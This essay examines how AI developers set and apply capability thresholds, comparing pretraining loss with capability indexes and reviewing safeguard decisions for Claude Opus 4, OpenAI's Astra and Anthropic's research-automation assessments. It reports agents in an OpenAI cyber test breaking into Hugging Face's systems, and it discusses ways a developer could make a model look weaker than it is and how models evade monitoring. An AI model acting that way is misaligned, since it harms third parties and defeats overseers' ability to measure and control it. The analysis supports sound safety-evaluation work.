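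Techkoll reports on a METR research note that found no matching break over the same period in either Epoch AI's index or METR's own. METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Improvements in this skill would raise benchmark scores but hardly affect the loss, and OpenAI's models may have relied on the two kinds of progress in different proportions over time. METR reviews its research notes less thoroughly than its papers.

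A company that applied a "double the rate" rule to OpenAI's loss would conclude that progress had far more than doubled in early 2026, but if it applied the rule to the index, it would see no change at that point. The ratio of 7 is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, only that it is above zero because some text is unpredictable. If that minimum is 0.60, going from 0.90 to 0.70 removes two-thirds of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.30, the same drop removes one-third.

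### When loss and the index reverse the order

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of his reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with their values on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
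| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index, 12 points behind o3. A year earlier, Ho and colleagues used Epoch AI's data and also estimated a higher score for o3 (2.51 at high effort) than for GPT-4.5 (2.09). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 index points apart. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss as one another, but their index values are 130, 133 and 140.

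This reversal would change decisions. Of the two models, only GPT-4.5 would cross a limit set at a loss of 0.89, and only o3 would cross one set at an index of 145. Moving either limit would not help, because the two measures rank the models in opposite order.

The disagreement is less troubling than a reversal between two tests of the same thing, because its cause is easy to identify. OpenAI gave o3 much more training in reasoning, and loss is measured before that training begins. If the danger comes from the finished model, o3 is the greater concern. But a low loss can still be an early warning, since a developer may be able to give a stronger pretrained model the same later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss alone would have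 missed nearly all of the progress between them.

A limit could make that gap more important, because developers that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build more capable ones despite the limit.

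### Gaming a limit and comparing developers

Developers normally want their models to look capable, so benchmark designers have to guard against inflated scores. Under a limit, a developer instead wants a model that looks worse at predicting text but works just as well. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, yet it could still be extremely capable.

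Auditors would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones. If a developer made its model give a probability of one in a million to one token in every thousand, each of those tokens would contribute 13.8 to the total loss, and the average loss would rise by up to 0.014, about half the difference between o3 and GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model further to recover abilities the developer had hidden. A harder problem is that a developer might have honest reasons to change its training objective or how it divides text into tokens, and it may be unclear whether this counts as gaming. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its model's predictions on a given dataset.

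Even without cheating, differences in how developers split text into tokens distort comparisons of loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of 6,000 characters equally well, with a total surprise (the sum of −ln p) of 1,200. One developer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, so the second model appears close to Pachocki's window and the first far from it, although both have a loss of 0.20 per character. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit per token would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not difficult.

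Choosing the text is a larger but manageable task. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, as oaoage notes. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily create a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would predict it unusually well, and the text would have to be long and varied enough for small differences in loss to be meaningful. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

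### Whether it matters that loss is remote from any threat

Pachocki acknowledges that one weakness of his measure is its detachment from actionable evaluations. A developer cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code whether a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This weakness nearly disqualifies the measure as a trigger for biological safeguards. The general index has the same weakness, although its benchmarks do at least test whether a model can perform tasks.

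The objection is weaker if the purpose is to slow down AI development as a whole. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about it because they think developers should slow down now for several reasons, including inadequate security and control of AI systems. They support a limit on loss but consider it "less good than other pacing proposals". Their main worry is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. Someone could steal these algorithms, and a company that left the agreement could use them all at once and quickly catch up with the earlier trend. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms.

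Kaplan proposes to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. If developers set limits on both loss and an index and had to stop when a model reached either one, the reversal in ranking between GPT-4.5 and o3 would do little harm, since each model would meet a limit on the measure where it is stronger. A developer could also use the same limits to schedule tests for particular dangers, testing the pretrained model early if its loss is low and the finished model if its index score is high.

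## How developers have decided when the evidence was unclear

A developer can use a general index or a limit on loss to decide when to test for a particular danger, but near a threshold the test results often conflict. Its decision then depends largely on its burden of proof. Some developers apply stronger safeguards only once they have shown that a model has the dangerous ability, while others apply them unless they have ruled the ability out. If the threshold is 60 and a model scores 62 on one reasonable test and 57 on another, the first kind of developer would hold off and the second would apply the safeguards.

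### How sure a developer needs to be

The right burden depends on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the loss from leaving out safeguards that the model did need. A developer that applies the safeguards expects to lose (1 − *p*)C, and one that leaves them out expects to lose *p*L. Applying them is better when *p*L is larger than (1 − *p*)C, which is the same as

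*p* > C / (C + L).

| Loss from a missed crossing, compared with the cost of needless safeguards | Apply safeguards when the probability of crossing exceeds |
|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

Waiting until one is 95 percent sure therefore makes sense only if needless safeguards are 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That might be true of halting a company's research for a year to prevent minor fraud, but it is hardly true of refusing some biology questions to prevent an epidemic.

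L includes only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent half of the total harm rather than all of it, L is halved and the 5 percent cutoff rises to 9.5 percent.

Test results change *p*. Suppose a developer thinks before testing that a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Its test is one that dangerous models pass 90 percent of the time and harmless ones 30 percent. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 dangerous ones and 560 harmless ones would fail, so a model that fails has a 3.4 percent chance of being dangerous, low enough to clear it under the 5 percent rule. With a weaker test, which dangerous models pass 80 percent of the time and harmless ones 40 percent, a model that fails still has a 7.7 percent chance of being dangerous. A cautious developer would still have to apply the safeguards, so it gains nothing by choosing a weak test. A developer that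 waits for proof of danger before applying safeguards has an incentive to choose a weak test.

### A margin below the threshold

Developers rarely calculate *p*. A simpler way to be cautious is to act at a score below the threshold. Suppose a model has to score 60 to be dangerous, and its scores across reasonable tests have a standard deviation of 5 points. The table gives the chance that a single test triggers safeguards, given the model's average score across all such tests.

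| Average score | Developer acts at 60 | Developer acts at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | nearly 0% | 2% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 55 | 16% | 84% |
| 60 | 50% | 98% |
| 65 | 84% | nearly 100% |

Without a margin, whether a model at 60 gets safeguards depends on the choice of test. With a margin of 10 points, almost any of the tests would trigger them. The margin shifts the instability to models that average about 50, which get safeguards on half the tests. Mistakes there are much less serious, because the developer either adds safeguards a little early or goes without ones it did not yet need.

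A developer can use a smaller margin if it runs more tests. If the tests' errors are independent, a margin of 8.2 points with one test, or 4.1 points with the average of four, limits the chance of missing a model whose true score is exactly 60 to 5 percent. The developer needs a separate allowance for any weakness that all four tests share, such as poor elicitation.

### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

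In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

One test was a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Claude Opus 4's system card, participants who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold increase would add significant risk.

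If the fivefold figure had been the only test, the model would have passed as safe. But each average had an error of 13 points either way. If the true averages were 38 and 50 percent, the model multiplied scores by 1.3, and if they were 12 and 76 percent, it multiplied them by 6.3. Another trial with different participants could easily have produced a multiple above five. Anthropic did not have to settle whether the true multiple was above five, because it asked whether it could rule the ability out.

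Anthropic also applied the precaution selectively. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, raised the average only to 42 percent and stayed under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still described Sonnet 4 as noticeably less capable in biology and chemistry.

The same report lists the ASL-3 measures. Smaller models called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous answers in real time. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around them, vets users who need an exemption, and adds controls against theft of the model's weights. These measures cost money and hinder some legitimate biologists, but they did not stop the release. The cost rule favours acting on a fairly low probability when safeguards do so much less harm than an epidemic would.

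### Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI applied both burdens to Astra within a month. On August 6, 2026, it concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

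OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it covered. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18. Some of the delay had a separate cause, which was that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

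On September 1, OpenAI went further and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the lower High level. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last three tests in the table.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
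| Reverse engineering of private programs, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking out of software like OpenAI's own | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The hardest "Elite" tasks among those 226 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

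Two trials on real, hardened software most closely matched the wording of the threshold. Experts could supervise for safety but could not offer Astra any ideas. Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself. In 29 hours it found new flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

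I think a stricter reader could plausibly have reached a different answer on the September finding from the same record. The threshold requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a browser and an operating system are only two. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on fully hardened targets. A committee that had only Irregular's results and insisted on proof might well have left Astra at High. Irregular also tested without public internet access, so its results may understate what Astra could do in a better scaffold.

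The August decision depended much less on the choice of tests. No result in the record could have ruled out the Critical level, and OpenAI had put its strictest controls on Astra before it knew the results of the later trials. The September finding mainly affected the conditions of release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a customer's task.

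This also restricts legitimate users. Security teams often write a harmless demonstration of an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completes 92 percent of such requests under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, but only 2.4 percent with its normal safeguards, so defenders outside the programme can rarely use Astra for this work.

### Four biology tests and two ways of counting

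OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology, this time without claiming to have shown that the model had reached that level. It based the decision on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, each with an indicative threshold based on the performance of human experts. Astra sometimes refuses to answer, so the system card gives a second score that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
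|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols, short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols, short answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scores above the line on two tests under ordinary scoring and on three if refusals count as correct. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound, which suits a developer trying to rule out a capability. OpenAI thinks the last two tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them, which would leave Astra above the line on one test and below it on another. A developer that had run only the test on published protocols would have found no cause for concern.

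The thresholds aren't equally strict. Three are roughly the score of an expert who outscores 80 percent of other experts. The threshold for hands-on knowledge is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question, which can be higher than most individual experts' scores.

OpenAI made the precautionary choice but added that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might eventually change that decision. With evidence this mixed, a cautious developer would have made the same decision using almost any other test suite, while a developer that wanted proof could have reached either decision depending on which tests it chose.

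OpenAI had an easier decision about the Critical level in biology. Astra fell short on all four current tests of biological design, three of which were new. It came closest on the older test, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set, so Astra's distance from them is less informative than it appears.

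### A survey in place of saturated tests

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It concluded in its report that the risk was "very low", but its test results were of little help in deciding. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite. On a second suite it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had relied on the judgment of the suite's designer to set that threshold.

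Saturation explains why a passing score was so uninformative. Suppose a test has become so easy for current models that dangerous ones pass 98 percent of the time and harmless ones 90 percent. If the developer thought beforehand that the model had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, a pass raises that only to 21 percent, so the developer's decision depends on what it already believed.

Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none believed that it met the threshold. They said it could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

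In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed this argument with access to some unpublished material. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish that. Its most serious complaint about the survey was that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so people who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as people who thought it was 45 percent. Under the cost rule, such answers could support leaving out safeguards only if a missed crossing were no worse than a false alarm. If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad, Anthropic needed to know whether its staff thought the chance was less than 5 percent. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write any number.

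Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the results, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026), summarising its original review, criticised the report for counting that missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

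Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the results to rule the next safety level in or out. Different wording, different staff or no follow-up could have changed the count, so a survey can be as sensitive to its design as a benchmark is. Anthropic would still have had to decide how many worried researchers were too many to rule that level out.

Another suite would probably not have changed the decision, since the score of 0.613 did not change it. If Anthropic had treated any score over a rule-out line as a reason for safeguards, the model would have triggered them by 0.013. The conclusion looks right in hindsight, but METR was persuaded largely by other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Much of that evidence did not exist when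 Anthropic decided.

METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. Better tests of staff replacement would not resolve this objection, because ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration.

### Just below a doubling

Anthropic's confidence fell with each new assessment. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the company again judged the threshold unmet, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model beat the best human performance on every task in the automated research suite, so the suite could no longer distinguish between strong models. Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time.

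The August 2026 report covered models as of July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic again concluded that it had not reached the threshold. It rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in February, according to a news report carried by Webull. The company was less confident because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

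Two of Anthropic's remaining measures gave quite different results for Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the older Mythos Preview. The research test alone would suggest a large jump in the ability that the threshold describes, rather than the routine update suggested by the index.

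By then the decision depended mostly on how large a speed-up AI provided. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as large but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

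*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that, for October, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the error is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate is about 1.97, and there is about a 48 percent chance that the true figure is above two. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. With a threshold of two, a developer that waits until a crossing is more likely than not would narrowly decide that it had not happened, while a developer that acts at a 5 percent chance would have acted long before.

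This decision was the most sensitive to the choice of measure. Slightly different benchmarks or a slightly different baseline would have moved the estimate past two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both judgments can be true because models should cross an early warning threshold before they become dangerous.

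### Tests that can still rule something out

Anthropic's difficulty is a general one. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Cost is part of the reason. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. The length of tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November update added tasks that take people far longer.

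To rule out an ability, a tester needs tasks that models still fail, and someone has to measure how long those tasks take people. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of writing the tasks. Tasks eight times as long would take 25,600 hours of specialists' time, and they would stay too hard for models for only one more year if the length of tasks models can complete kept doubling every four months.

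Tasks that require judgment are harder for models. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks can still provide evidence that a model falls short of a good researcher. But people have to grade them, which is slow, and graders may disagree about what counts as useful. A developer that switches from checkable tasks to these can again measure improvement beyond the level where models had reached the top score, but its results are less objective.

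### Constant alarms and interested judges

Caution has made several of these decisions less dependent on the details of the evaluations. Claude Opus 4 would have received its safeguards under most reasonable versions of the uplift trial, and Astra's biology safeguards didn't depend on how OpenAI counted refusals. Both developers could tolerate conflicting results because they treated the conflict as a reason to apply safeguards.

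But a cautious developer will raise many false alarms. If it adds safeguards whenever the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is above 5 percent, then 19 in 20 models right at that cutoff will get safeguards they did not need. The rule should produce this result when missing a crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, though critics could cite it as proof that the rule is too strict. Once tests saturate, the developer can't rule out the ability for any new model of similar strength, so it adds safeguards at every release and the tests no longer help it decide which models need them.

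How much this matters depends on what the alarm triggers. Permanent classifiers for biology questions are tolerable, especially since later models will seldom be weaker. Halting development every time would be far more disruptive, so C is larger and the rule requires a higher probability. A developer could sensibly start monitoring at a probability of 5 percent and stop training only at 50 percent. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August, when it monitored everything, paused the work that could not meet its security requirements, and let the rest continue.

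Caution also does little good if the developer estimates the probability itself and has an interest in the answer. Even an honest company may weigh the two errors differently from the public. Suppose a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm for society as a whole, but the company bears the full cost of needless safeguards and only a tenth of the harm from a missed danger. For the company, a missed crossing is then only 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, so it would wait until the probability of a crossing passed 34 percent. If it bore only a hundredth of the harm, it would wait until the probability passed 84 percent, and so act far too late even if it read every test correctly.

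The developer can also change the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote two thresholds between its February and August reports. The one for new weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The new wording is more specific but excludes some models that the old wording would have covered.

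Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects labs to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. He would still prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because companies in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons to discount one.

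Outside review helps, within limits that the developer sets. For the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review altogether, though it redacted nothing. By November, Anthropic could only redact, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone worried about rapid AI progress. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word about evidence that, as METR acknowledges, often had several plausible interpretations.

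Outsiders can at least consider whether a finding benefits the developer. OpenAI delayed its most capable model and restricted what customers could do with it, so it had little to gain from exaggerating Astra's abilities, apart from some publicity. Anthropic's finding that it had not reached a doubling spared it further obligations. Reviewers with limited time and access would do better to focus on findings that spare the developer obligations, starting with any in which the developer's own estimate is within a few percent of the threshold.
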